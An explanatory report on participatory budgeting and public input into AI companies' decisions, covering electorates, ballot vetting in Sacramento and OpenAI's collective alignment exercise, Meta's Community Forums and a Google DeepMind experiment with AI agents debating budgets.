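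The researchers compared actual votes across the state and found that online and in-person voters had chosen nearly the same projects. Across 440 projects, a project's share of the in-person vote accounted for 84 percent of the variation in its share of the online vote. Online voters were not measurably less supportive of the 44 projects that clearly redistributed money to the poor.

This agreement between rich and poor voters may be less reassuring than it looks. Voters knew little about the projects, and both groups favoured items that came early on the ballot or had longer descriptions. Moving a project from first place to twentieth lowered its support by about 1.5 percentage points. Earlier public meetings had also chosen what went on the ballot, and may have removed proposals that rich and poor voters would have disagreed about.

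### Later elections

Supporters of participatory budgeting often cite *Testing the Participation Hypothesis* (2023), which examined whether New York participants became more likely to vote in ordinary elections. The study linked participants to the state's voter records and compared them with voters in council districts without a participatory budget. It used coarsened exact matching, which groups people with similar characteristics and compares them only within each group. Participants were on average 8.4 percentage points more likely to vote in later elections. The effect was greater for young people, poorer and less educated people, Black voters, and people whose race was in the minority in their neighbourhood.

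Signal Cleveland's *Issue 38 debaters used the same study to prove points* reports that the figure came up in a campaign over whether Cleveland should adopt participatory budgeting. *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation* reports similar evidence from Prague, where turnout in local elections rose by 3 percentage points in districts that introduced the process, compared with districts that didn't.

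None of this shows that participants represent their city. The New York study measures what happened to people after they took part, so a process that attracted only homeowners could produce the same 8.4-point effect. A larger effect on poorer voters doesn't mean that many of them took part. Voter records also leave out non-citizens and children, two of the groups that participatory budgeting does most to include. Matching can account only for characteristics in the data, so participants may already have been getting more interested in politics than the non-participants they were matched with.

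This is still a benefit for cities. But participants at an AI company don't elect its board, so they could use their new habit only in general politics.

### Getting other people to take part

Who votes depends heavily on how people hear about the process. In New York's 2014–15 round, 43 percent of all voters were white. Among those who heard about the vote online or through social media, 72 percent were white and 78 percent had incomes of $50,000 or more. Among those who heard because someone came to their door, 71 percent were people of colour and 57 percent earned under $50,000. Half of the voters who heard through a school faced some barrier to voting in regular elections, compared with 23 percent of all voters.

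Hagelskamp and colleagues found the same pattern across communities. Places where more voters had heard from a community group had more voters of colour (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match), and places that relied more on online publicity had more voters with incomes of at least $100,000 (0.81). Some of this may reflect where organisers chose to knock on doors, but it fits what Garcia saw on the street. Nearly every community still used email and social media because they are cheap.

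Personal outreach takes paid staff or established neighbourhood groups, and it may bring in few extra people. In Seattle, which gives residents vouchers to donate to political candidates, campaigners used door-knocking, texts, emails and digital adverts to contact a randomly chosen group of young voters and voters of colour, and left another group alone. *If We Build It, Only Some Will Come* reports that the contacted group was only 0.37 percentage points more likely to use the vouchers, or about one extra person for every 270 on the contact list.

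Emails and texts alone can raise turnout, as Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon found in *A Get Out The Vote (GOTV) Experiment*, a randomized trial with 43,384 people in Rio Grande do Sul. But a sponsor can message only people whose contact details it has, and for an AI company that means its customers and hardly anyone else.

Changing the eligibility rules is a less expensive way to widen participation. In New York's 2014–15 round, 12 percent of voters were too young for regular elections and 10 percent were not citizens, so the rules alone brought in more than a fifth of voters. Similar rules apply to The People's Money, a newer citywide process that New York City funded with $4 million in a recent round. The main risk is uneven turnout, because an enthusiastic school can bring in many voters at once. In the places that Hagelskamp and colleagues studied, under-18s made up from 0 to 40 percent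 of survey respondents. Organisers must also check who is eligible without frightening off people who avoid showing documents.

Payment and childcare would help people who otherwise couldn't spare an evening, but New York's districts provided childcare at only 13 percent of their assemblies. Payment is expensive for small budgets. Paying 500 people $20 an hour for 20 hours' work costs $200,000, which is a fifth of a typical New York district's $1 million but only 0.4 percent of a $50 million fund. Low pay could also skew who takes part. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Dai and other researchers at a workshop on public feedback for AI were unsure how this affects who signs up.

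Selection by lot deals with self-selection most directly. Organisers write to a large random sample of households, ask who is willing, and draw a smaller group from the volunteers that matches the population in age, income, education and similar traits. The citizens' assemblies that One Project wants for AI red lines would work this way. Most people invited decline, so some self-selection remains. Organisers can correct for age or schooling, which they can measure, but correcting for distrust of the sponsor is much harder.

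A lottery also excludes nearly everyone from arguing for projects and voting on them, and limits any effect of participation on later turnout to a few hundred people. Very small groups may not be represented at all, since even a minority that makes up 1 percent of the population gets only one place on a panel of 100. For local works, where thousands of people know which crossing is dangerous, an open vote with serious outreach is probably better. A lottery makes more sense when the work takes days of study and the affected population is too large or scattered to canvass, as is the case for most decisions about AI safety.

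### Who is an AI developer's public?

An AI developer has at least five plausible electorates, each with a fair claim to vote. It can't settle who may vote by where people live and a minimum age, as a city can.

Users are easy to reach, the company can check their accounts, and they know how the product behaves. But consulting only users would leave out, for example, a translator who lost work to a chatbot and refuses to use one. Dai, who has studied what people post about ChatGPT on Reddit, calls its users "a very particular choice" of public. She describes poll results in which Claude users and AI experts were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. In Cook County, people who wanted to take part had much the same priorities as people who didn't, but it would be rash to expect the same of users and non-users of AI.

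Citizens of the developer's home country have some means of enforcing what they decide, because their government can regulate the developer. But limiting the vote to them would leave people in Lagos or Manila with no say over a system they use every day. Affected workers have a strong claim to a say in decisions about jobs, but someone would have to decide whether a particular person lost their job because of AI or a weak economy.

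Neighbours of data centres are the easiest group to locate. They live with the construction, the noise and the demand for power and water, and the wider public supports them more than AI companies tend to assume. Dai cites national polls in which new data centres were as unpopular as nuclear and coal plants, or more so. These burdens and this public support give neighbours a good claim to decide on local spending, but not an obviously better claim than anyone else to decide which tests a model should undergo.

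A worldwide electorate best fits the largest dangers, since a pathogen designed with a model's help would spread across borders, but it is also the hardest to assemble. A panel of 1,000 people in proportion to world population would have roughly 180 members from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. An American company might find that hard to accept, and could not easily recruit the Chinese members. Developers have made different choices in their own consultations. Anthropic's 2023 panel consisted of Americans, while OpenAI's 2025 participant pool included people from several countries.

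The choice can decide the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a developer has enough money for one safety project, and the world consists of 100,000 people. One project would test how a chatbot treats users in distress, another would track which jobs AI is replacing, and the last would check whether the model's safeguards work in languages other than English. Each person supports one project:

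| Group | People | Distress | Jobs | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the home country | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Non-users in the home country | 10,000 | 2,000 | 7,500 | 500 |
| Users abroad | 20,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Non-users abroad | 60,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

If only users vote, the distress project wins with 14,000 votes to 11,500 for languages and 4,500 for jobs. If only people in the home country vote, the jobs project wins with 10,000 votes to 8,000 for distress and 2,000 for languages. If everyone votes, the languages project wins with 42,000 votes to 32,000 for jobs and 26,000 for distress.

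Those totals assume that every eligible person votes, which never happens. Suppose instead that the developer opens the vote to the whole world and advertises it inside its own product, so that 10 percent of users vote but only 1 percent of everyone else. Overall turnout is 3.7 percent, which would be respectable for a participatory budget. The distress project, the users' choice, still wins with 1,520 votes, against 1,455 for languages and 725 for jobs, even though everyone was invited to vote.

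Results could also swing from year to year as different people take part, particularly after an accident or scandal. In 2020, answers to a budget survey in Austin, Texas, shifted sharply on police funding. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) examines whether opinions had changed or different people had answered. In 2021 the mix of participants looked much as it had before the shift, yet support for cutting police funding persisted, and a follow-up survey also pointed to a real change of opinion. Austin could tell the difference only because it had collected demographic information each time. A developer would need to do the same, and also record whether each voter uses its products.

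An AI company could let different groups make different decisions instead of relying on one electorate. People living near a data centre could control a fund for their area, and workers in an occupation exposed to AI could choose which studies of AI's effects on their work to fund. For dangers that affect everyone, a panel drawn by lot from many countries would be more defensible than an open vote, even though a global lottery would have gaps. If the company alone decides how much money each group controls and how many seats each country gets, it can strongly influence which projects win before anyone has proposed one.

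## Who decides which options reach the vote

Voters can choose only from the options on the ballot, however well they represent the public. Officials usually vet proposals first, as in Paris, and someone has to combine duplicates and write the descriptions voters read. The people who do this work have some control over the result. A sponsor could avoid a popular project without interfering with the vote by keeping the project off the ballot.

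### Sacramento's ballot

The City of Sacramento (2023) published an unusually detailed evaluation of its first participatory budget, which ran from 2021 to 2022. The firm Third Plateau observed each phase and surveyed participants. Two high-need areas of the California city each had $500,000 in sales tax revenue to allocate.

| Step | Who did it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting ideas | 508 people from anywhere in the city | 550 ideas |
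| Checking feasibility | City staff | 550 ideas, with advice on which were realistic |
| Scoring, merging and drafting | 34 delegates, falling to 22 | At most 25 proposals |
| Voting | 853 voters | 10 funded projects |

At least 525 ideas were dropped or merged before the vote, and voters then rejected no more than 15 proposals. The ballots had room for about one proposal for every 22 ideas, compared with one for every eight in Paris in 2025. In the southern area, each voter could pick 10 projects from a ballot of up to 15, so most of the choosing happened before the vote.

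The delegates were volunteers with a connection to the two areas. So few people applied that the organisers accepted all 42 who were eligible, and eight dropped out early. Delegates scored each idea on how much the community needed it, how much difference it would make and how it would affect equity. Detailed ideas scored higher than brief ones, which favoured people who wrote well. Some delegates had submitted their own ideas and could explain them in meetings, an advantage other residents didn't have.

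The delegates also had to set limits on project costs before they had read the ideas. They asked to read the ideas first, but the facilitators kept to the planned order. The northern delegates set a maximum of $250,000 and the southern delegates $100,000, although one winning project in the south later received $125,000. A cost limit can rule out a whole class of projects without anyone having to argue against any of them.

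City staff had less control than one might expect. They gave delegates an initial view of which ideas were feasible, and later answered questions about laws and regulations, costs, and what the city was already doing. Cost was the hardest of these to judge. Staff estimated that a typical community garden in an existing park would cost at least $300,000, and that buying land could push the total well past the $500,000 available. They decided that pricing hundreds of vague ideas was neither feasible nor appropriate. A project called Garden and Farmers Market later won with a request for $150,000. It may have been a different kind of garden, but if staff had applied their estimate strictly, voters might never have seen it.

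The delegates mostly complained that officials helped too little. Nobody had taught them how to turn a one- or two-sentence idea into a proposal with a budget, and they often didn't know whether the city would pay for something anyway. Good ideas can fail at this stage without anyone rejecting them, because no one with the right knowledge works on them.

One delegate counted 45 ideas about housing and homelessness in the southeast alone, far more than any ballot could hold. Delegates had a great deal of freedom in merging similar ideas. They chose which parts to keep and sometimes changed the originals substantially. A few said afterwards that the changed proposals no longer represented what the community had asked for.

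Where staff merge the proposals, they get this freedom instead, and they can use it to change the winner without rejecting any proposal. Suppose 100 people have one vote each. Forty want outside audits of an AI company's safety claims, 35 want better controls for parents and 25 want tests in more languages, so audits win. If staff split the audit proposal into one for chatbots and one for coding tools, its supporters may divide 20 to 20, and the controls for parents would then win with 35. Staff could also defeat a popular idea by merging it with an unpopular one. Letting people vote for several projects, as Sacramento did, makes splitting less harmful but doesn't solve the problem of bad mergers.

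The worst dispute of the Sacramento process was over whether the ballot should name the local organisations that would receive the money, as some delegates wanted. The city objected because delegates who ran such organisations could write proposals to fund themselves. The final ballot named no organisations, so people voted for literacy support in general, and the providers were chosen later. Delegates feared that well-connected nonprofits would then get the grants.

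The city's objection was sound, but the change took a decision away from voters. Everyone eventually agreed to give that decision to a separate panel of six delegates and six members of the citizen committee that oversees the sales tax. The same problem could arise if voters chose "an independent audit" and the AI developer then chose the auditor.

Third Plateau measured the filtering by comparing the topics of residents' ideas, the ballot proposals and the winning proposals. The ballot largely followed the most common topics, but delegates also put forward proposals on job training and transport, which residents had suggested less often. Voters funded some of these, including a van for young people in one neighbourhood. They rejected all three proposals about parks and recreation, the most common topic among the ideas.

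It is hard to say that the delegates distorted what people wanted, because submitters and voters wanted different things. A ballot that matched the submitted ideas exactly could have suited voters worse. Comparing topics also can't show when a good proposal lost to a weaker one on the same subject. But it would show whether a whole subject had disappeared, and any sponsor could publish such a comparison with little effort.

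### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

The best-documented case of an AI developer vetting public input concerns rules for model behaviour rather than spending. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI paid outside teams to experiment with public input in 2023, and in early 2025 it began asking people about model behaviour directly. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilots with about 1,000 people that informed some changes to the version it released that February.

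OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, a larger account published in August 2025, describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

Residents wrote the ideas in Sacramento, whereas in this exercise OpenAI chose the prompts and generated all the answers, three of which it designed to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants ranked the answers and could also write their own criteria for a good one. But the exercise was about how a chatbot should reply, so someone who thought OpenAI should test its models for longer, or spend more on preventing misuse, had no obvious place to say so.

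The participants had never been asked to read the Spec. To find where they disagreed with it, OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec's rules. The model and the participants agreed about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

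The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement one pair of answers at a time, a random ranking would score about 50 percent. OpenAI also says that the ranking model's earlier training used data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. A model that leans towards answers people like will tend to agree with people even where the written rule supports a different answer. OpenAI looked for possible changes where participants and the model disagreed most, so a disagreement between participants and the written rules was unlikely to become a proposal if the model's rankings matched the participants'.

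OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept the wording that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants widely shared, so it could easily drop a change at this stage that mattered greatly to people in one country.

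OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the drafts against the company's safety policy, practical constraints, product changes already under way, and risks that the participants' answers couldn't reveal. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set some aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one adopted change and the reasons for the two main refusals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the same three decisions.

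| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fitted OpenAI's existing intentions but needed more research and product work |

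The change OpenAI adopted was small. The old rule already allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them, and the new rule kept that condition. Many participants wanted OpenAI to allow tailored content too, but it didn't change its position on that.

Erotica is a less clear case because OpenAI said it agreed in principle. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company was already considering such a mode at the time of the February 2025 update, so later allowing erotica would be poor evidence that the August participants had changed the company's mind.

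Participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledges this and says its interpretation may not match what participants meant. It also says it could be sure only by going back and asking them about each proposed change and its effects. OpenAI seems well able to do this, since it had just recruited 1,000 people and had each of them write explanations. In a second round, it could have told them about the risk of political targeting and asked whether they still wanted tailored content.

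### Which rules the public can reach

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by authority. Rules at the top, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb, apply no matter what a user or an outside software developer asks for. Rules lower down are defaults, such as those on tone, which people can change by telling the model what they want. OpenAI said in August 2025 that the higher a rule ranks, the less likely public input is to change it.

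This arrangement gives the public the most influence over rules that people can often change for themselves, and the least over rules that nobody outside OpenAI can escape. There is a reasonable safety argument for it, since a mistake in a rule about weapons could do far more damage than a mistake about tone. But the top rules also determine how much the company may restrict everyone, so a public check would be worth most there. OpenAI could give people more say over these rules without changing them directly in response to a survey, for example by publishing a formal answer to any objection that enough participants shared.

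Similarly, OpenAI sorted proposals into those that clarify a rule and those that change its principle. Clarifications are easier for the company to accept because it already agrees with them. The company also decides which group a proposal belongs in.

OpenAI has kept the decision inside the company for later versions of the Spec, and members of the public have no vote at any step. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) says that any employee can comment or propose a change, and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. It attributes many changes since 2024 to public feedback and mentions collective alignment as one way of gathering it. Other updates come from problems that staff find, changes in company policy, and new products.

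OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says this responds to models that take more consequential actions and need better judgement. The company still writes the document and sets the boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged.

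He did find changes to individual rules. OpenAI lowered a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level to one that users can override. It also removed sections telling models to love humanity and be curious, and described the cuts as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The disagreement matters because, if only major changes go to the public, whoever decides which changes are minor also decides what the public gets to consider.

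### The case for vetting

Holding a vote without vetting the proposals would be unfair to voters, who could choose something illegal, or something that cost ten times the budget, and get nothing. That would confirm the fears of people in Chicago who refused to vote because they expected the city to do nothing. At an AI developer, some proposals could also be dangerous. For example, a well-meaning plan to publish every method that gets past a model's safeguards would help attackers before the company could fix the weaknesses.

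OpenAI's refusal of tailored political content rests on a different and rather good argument. Each participant saw one conversation at a time. A campaign message written for young renters looks harmless on its own, but a system that writes a different message for every voter in a country could be used for manipulation on a huge scale. The company can see that risk better than someone ranking four answers. Participants likewise judged erotica without having to weigh it against children's safety. The exercise didn't test whether ordinary people can weigh such risks once somebody explains them.

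Sponsors also cite feasibility to reject options they would rather not pursue. A city may lack the legal power to change a bus route, which is a real constraint, but a decision not to spend money on buses is a choice that residents might want to change. OpenAI's internal review considered both kinds of reason together. Difficulty in telling what a user intends limits what a model can do, but product changes already under way are the company's own plans, and public input can't have much effect on those plans if it always gives way to them.

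The criticism that the sponsor sets the agenda therefore applies more to OpenAI than to Sacramento. Sacramento's city council made the largest decision, providing $1 million after the citizen committee had recommended $15 million, but residents then supplied the ideas, shaped the proposals and voted on the result. OpenAI chose the questions, the possible answers, the method of measuring disagreement and the final changes, and it gave participants no way to insist on anything. The company was open about most of this and published the participants' responses for others to study, which makes the exercise useful research.

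### Safeguards

The easiest protection is for the sponsor to publish its reasons. For every proposal, it would post the original wording, its decision, and the rule and evidence behind it. It would have to write the rules before seeing the proposals, so that it couldn't invent one to suit a particular case. Sacramento had no rule on conflicts of interest when its delegates began work, and some of them learned only later that serving as a delegate could disqualify their organisations from funding. The published reasons should also distinguish what the sponsor can't do from what it has decided not to do, because only inability is a good reason to keep a proposal off the ballot without consulting anyone.

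An AI developer can't make public some of its reasons for refusing proposals. If a proposal would expose an unfixed weakness in a model, explaining the refusal might expose it too. An outside reviewer could read the full reason in confidence and publish only whether it justified the refusal. The company should also report how many proposals it refused for confidential reasons, so that people can see whether such refusals become routine.

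Proposers should be able to appeal a rejection, merger or rewrite to someone who took no part in the original decision. For mergers, the simplest remedy is to let proposers withdraw and have their original proposal considered on its own. Porto Alegre went further and returned technical changes to the participants for another decision. Appeals take time, and Sacramento's process ran seven months late even without them, so a company would need short deadlines and a limit on the number of rounds per dispute.

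An independent body could take over all the vetting. Sacramento's panel of twelve is a modest model, though it chose the organisations that would carry out projects rather than the projects on the ballot. At an AI developer, a similar panel might combine participants with specialists who have no financial ties to the company. Someone other than the company would have to appoint its members. The panel would also need its own conflict-of-interest rules, since outsiders have interests too. When $25,000 was left over after Sacramento's vote, a few delegates tried to direct it to projects they had worked on or preferred, and the organisers refused.

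Even an independent panel would depend on the company for cost estimates. Only the company knows how much computer time a test of its newest model would take, and it could keep a project it disliked off the ballot by quoting a price higher than the whole budget. The panel would need access to the figures behind the company's estimates and the right to publish estimates of its own. It would also need the power to put a proposal on the ballot over the company's objection, unless the proposal was illegal or dangerous. The company could state its objection in the ballot description for voters to weigh.

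## Whether ordinary people can judge technical and confidential choices

Even if the ballot is fair, voters have to judge the proposals on it. Most people can tell whether a crossing near their home is dangerous, but not whether a proposed test of an AI model is promising.

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, sets out the case for leaving such choices to experts, though she thinks the public should share in them. She takes much of it from the French physicist and philosopher Étienne Klein, who argues that science settles questions by testing, not agreement, and has to give more weight to people who know the subject. A vote gives everyone's opinion the same weight. People also hear exaggerated accounts of AI's dangers and promise, so they might vote according to the news rather than the risks.

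Secrecy makes these choices even harder to judge. A company won't want to tell voters which weaknesses it hasn't fixed, what its unreleased models can do, or which products it plans to sell. A voter with a doctorate in computer science would still lack facts that the company's staff have. Models also change so fast that by the time people have studied a danger, it may no longer be the one that matters most.

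### Ends and means

The usual reply is that the public should set the goals and let experts decide how to meet them. Residents of Porto Alegre could rank a sewer above a paved road without knowing how wide the pipes should be. People could similarly decide that protecting children from harmful chatbots matters more than catching deepfakes, and leave researchers to work out how to protect them. Ter-Minassian makes the related point that many decisions about AI depend on effects anyone can relate to, such as lost privacy or jobs.

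This works well enough when people don't much mind which means the experts pick. Biological weapons are a harder case. Almost everyone wants AI models to refuse to help a terrorist make a pathogen, and almost everyone wants them to help scientists find cures. Suppose a model gets a million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people trying to make a weapon, and the company can set its safety filter in two ways. The figures are invented:

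| Filter | Dangerous questions blocked | Legitimate questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70 of 100 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 95 of 100 | 20,000 |

The strict filter blocks 25 more dangerous questions and 19,000 more legitimate ones, or 760 legitimate questions for each dangerous one. Only an engineer could produce these figures, but engineering can't settle whether the tradeoff is worth it. A public vote for "preventing biological weapons" doesn't settle it either. If the engineers then pick the setting, they are making a choice about ends by deciding how much medical research to give up.

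The company could also check scientists' credentials and give the approved ones an unfiltered model. That would spare most researchers the filter, but it would take staff time and shut out a student at a small university who can't easily prove who she is. It would also raise a question of fairness between rich and poor laboratories, which nobody considered when voting.

It would be better for experts to estimate what each option would do and say where they disagree, and for the public to choose among the options. Choosing this way is harder than naming a priority, because people have to understand the estimates and decide whether to trust them. As with cost estimates, outsiders would need to check the company's figures.

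In France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, the government set the goal and 150 people drawn by lot worked out how to meet it, the reverse of the usual division. The goal was to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. Over seven sessions, with help from legal and technical experts, the participants produced 149 proposals. Ter-Minassian takes this as evidence that ordinary people can deal with complex subjects. It does show that they can turn a technical goal into concrete measures, but it is weaker evidence that the measures were good. Some participants also felt that the experts were steering them, particularly when the advice went against what they wanted.

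### Meta's Community Forums

Much of the evidence on how people judge questions about AI after studying them comes from Meta, which has run a series of Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums use deliberative polling, in which organisers survey a representative sample of people and give them a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. The participants then discuss the proposals by video in groups of eight to ten, put questions to experts and answer the survey again. In most of the forums on AI, a control group answered both surveys without deliberating, so that researchers could tell whether the event had changed people's minds.

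| Forum | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 pilot | 257 in five countries | Climate misinformation |
| 2022 | More than 6,000 in 32 countries | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Principles for how chatbots treat users |
| October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should personalise their help and interact with users |
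| November 2025 | 319 in the US | What AI glasses may record, and who decides |
| November 2025, industry-wide | 503 in India and the US | What AI agents should do, and with what safeguards |

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the 2023 forum, in which participants considered 38 proposals over a weekend. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) did the same for the forum on AI glasses. Opinions moved substantially on some questions in both:

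| View | Country and year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed chatbots using past conversations without telling the user | US, 2023 | 35.7% | 51.8% |
| Wanted chatbots to be human-like | Spain, 2023 | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| Wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, not romance | US, 2023 | 67.6% | 72.8% |
| Opposed AI glasses that decide for themselves what to record | US, 2025 | 54.7% | 72.7% |
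| Wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules for AI glasses | US, 2025 | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Wanted no rules on using AI glasses in public | US, 2025 | 35.8% | 24.3% |

Much of this shift came from people forming an opinion rather than changing one. Opposition to glasses that record on their own rose by 18 points, but support fell by only 2.2. The rest of the increase came from people who had been neutral or unsure.

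Meta may have slightly exaggerated how much opinions changed. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for the company in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, reported that perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5 percent. In Chang and colleagues' main results, 20.5 points is the largest gain on a knowledge question, and the largest change on any proposal was about 16 points.

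The answers to the knowledge questions give the sceptics some support. Participants learned quite a lot about some topics, such as what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up. But even after the briefing and the weekend, in every country fewer than half could pick out an accurate definition of how AI chatbots work. In the United States the share rose from 29.5 to 37.3 percent, and in Brazil it fell slightly.

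A lack of technical knowledge matters less than it seems to for the questions Meta asked. People can decide whether a chatbot should tell them it's a machine without knowing how it works, though they would need to know a good deal more to choose between two methods of detecting deception in a model.

The forums on AI all dealt with how a product should treat its users or the people around them, and nearly everyone has some experience of being interrupted, recorded or misled. In none of them did participants divide money among risks. In October 2025 Stanford's lab also ran *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in that state's consumer AI law. Those proposals concerned rules for decision-making algorithms, not research spending. The forums are therefore much stronger evidence for giving people a say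 in deployment priorities than for letting them pick safety research.

Surveys also can't show that people's considered opinions lead to better AI. Anthropic tested this more directly in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to gather principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans and then trained a model on those principles. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on principles written inside the company. That is encouraging, but reducing bias is only one of the things a developer has to get right.

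### What the companies did with the answers

Meta says the forum on virtual reality contributed directly to one product change, a tool called mute assist that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. It makes broader claims about the chatbot forum. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says participants guided its notices to users and its approach to what chatbots remember, and helped staff choose a more neutral default style. These claims are all plausible, but they are Meta's own account and concern features the company might have wanted anyway.

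Meta's rules on romance went against what most forum participants wanted. In all four countries, more than 70 percent had wanted chatbots to keep to friendly companionship with users of any age. In August 2025, nearly two years after the forum, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could do. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta called those passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

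Another problem is that people can approve a general principle without seeing all the ways a company might apply it, as Meta's use of chat data shows. In the 2023 forum, large majorities agreed that chatbots could use past conversations to give the best experience, provided that the user was informed. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes how Facebook extended its privacy policy in December 2025 to cover conversations with Meta's AI. The forum's proposals had referred to a better experience for the user and didn't mention advertising, but a company could cite the vote in support of both.

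After the 2024 forum, Meta said it would publish more about how it used the results, and Stanford's lab planned calls to tell participants in every forum since 2022 how Meta had responded, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Those calls would at least let participants object if Meta had misunderstood them.

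The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 brought in five more companies: Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants were happy to let AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, do low-risk work. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks but more open to them if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them from a user's location or language.

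The companies welcomed the findings without saying what they would change. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* that the findings underscored the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the findings but no resulting product change.

### Google DeepMind's budget experiment

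Researchers at Google DeepMind have come closest to testing participatory budgeting for AI safety. In November 2026 they published an experiment in which AI agents debated how to divide a budget on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) hoped that such agents could join far more discussions than a person has time for, including technical ones.

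The participants were Americans recruited through an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Of the 814 people who finished, 68 had failed an attention check, which left 746. Each person tried three processes in random order, each on a topic drawn at random from six: biological research, cybersecurity, deepfakes, the economy, education and privacy. For each topic, participants divided 100 percent of a budget among four priorities. The priorities for biological research were freedom for scientists, tight restrictions, new treatments, and making developers responsible when people use their AI to create bioweapons.

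| Process | How it worked | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant debated with four AI agents, each playing an invented person | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An AI agent interviewed the participant, then debated with other agents on the participant's behalf | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself, also using mock interviews with four invented people | 6.1 |

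People liked speaking for themselves best, followed by having an agent in a debate, then handing their views to a single model. They rated direct discussion and pluralistic agents about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion. That figure fits a separate satisfaction questionnaire better than the scores out of 10, on which agents closed only a little over half the gap.

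Participants also gave their own preferred budgets before and after each process. These changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points with direct discussion and 13.9 with pluralistic agents. The difference is small but statistically significant, plausibly because people reconsider more when they have to answer objections themselves. Some of the change is probably random, since people often answer the same question differently the second time, and the experiment had no group that simply answered twice to measure this. The experiment also couldn't show whether people moved towards a better budget or just towards what the AI agents argued for.

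#### Wordier and less cooperative agents

Before involving real people, the researchers ran 5,947 debates among agents representing invented people. They varied the agents' instructions at random and measured how close the group's final budget came to what each invented person wanted. Agents had more influence when they spoke later or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Among the underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Telling an agent to argue more logically, rather than with stories and emotional appeals, had no significant effect.

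The researchers repeated the experiment using only Google's Gemini models. A group's budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes if that person had an agent in the group. Each additional 10 words per message brought it 0.36 points closer. At that rate, lengthening messages from 5 words to 100 would bring the budget about 3.4 points closer, more than half the benefit of having an agent.

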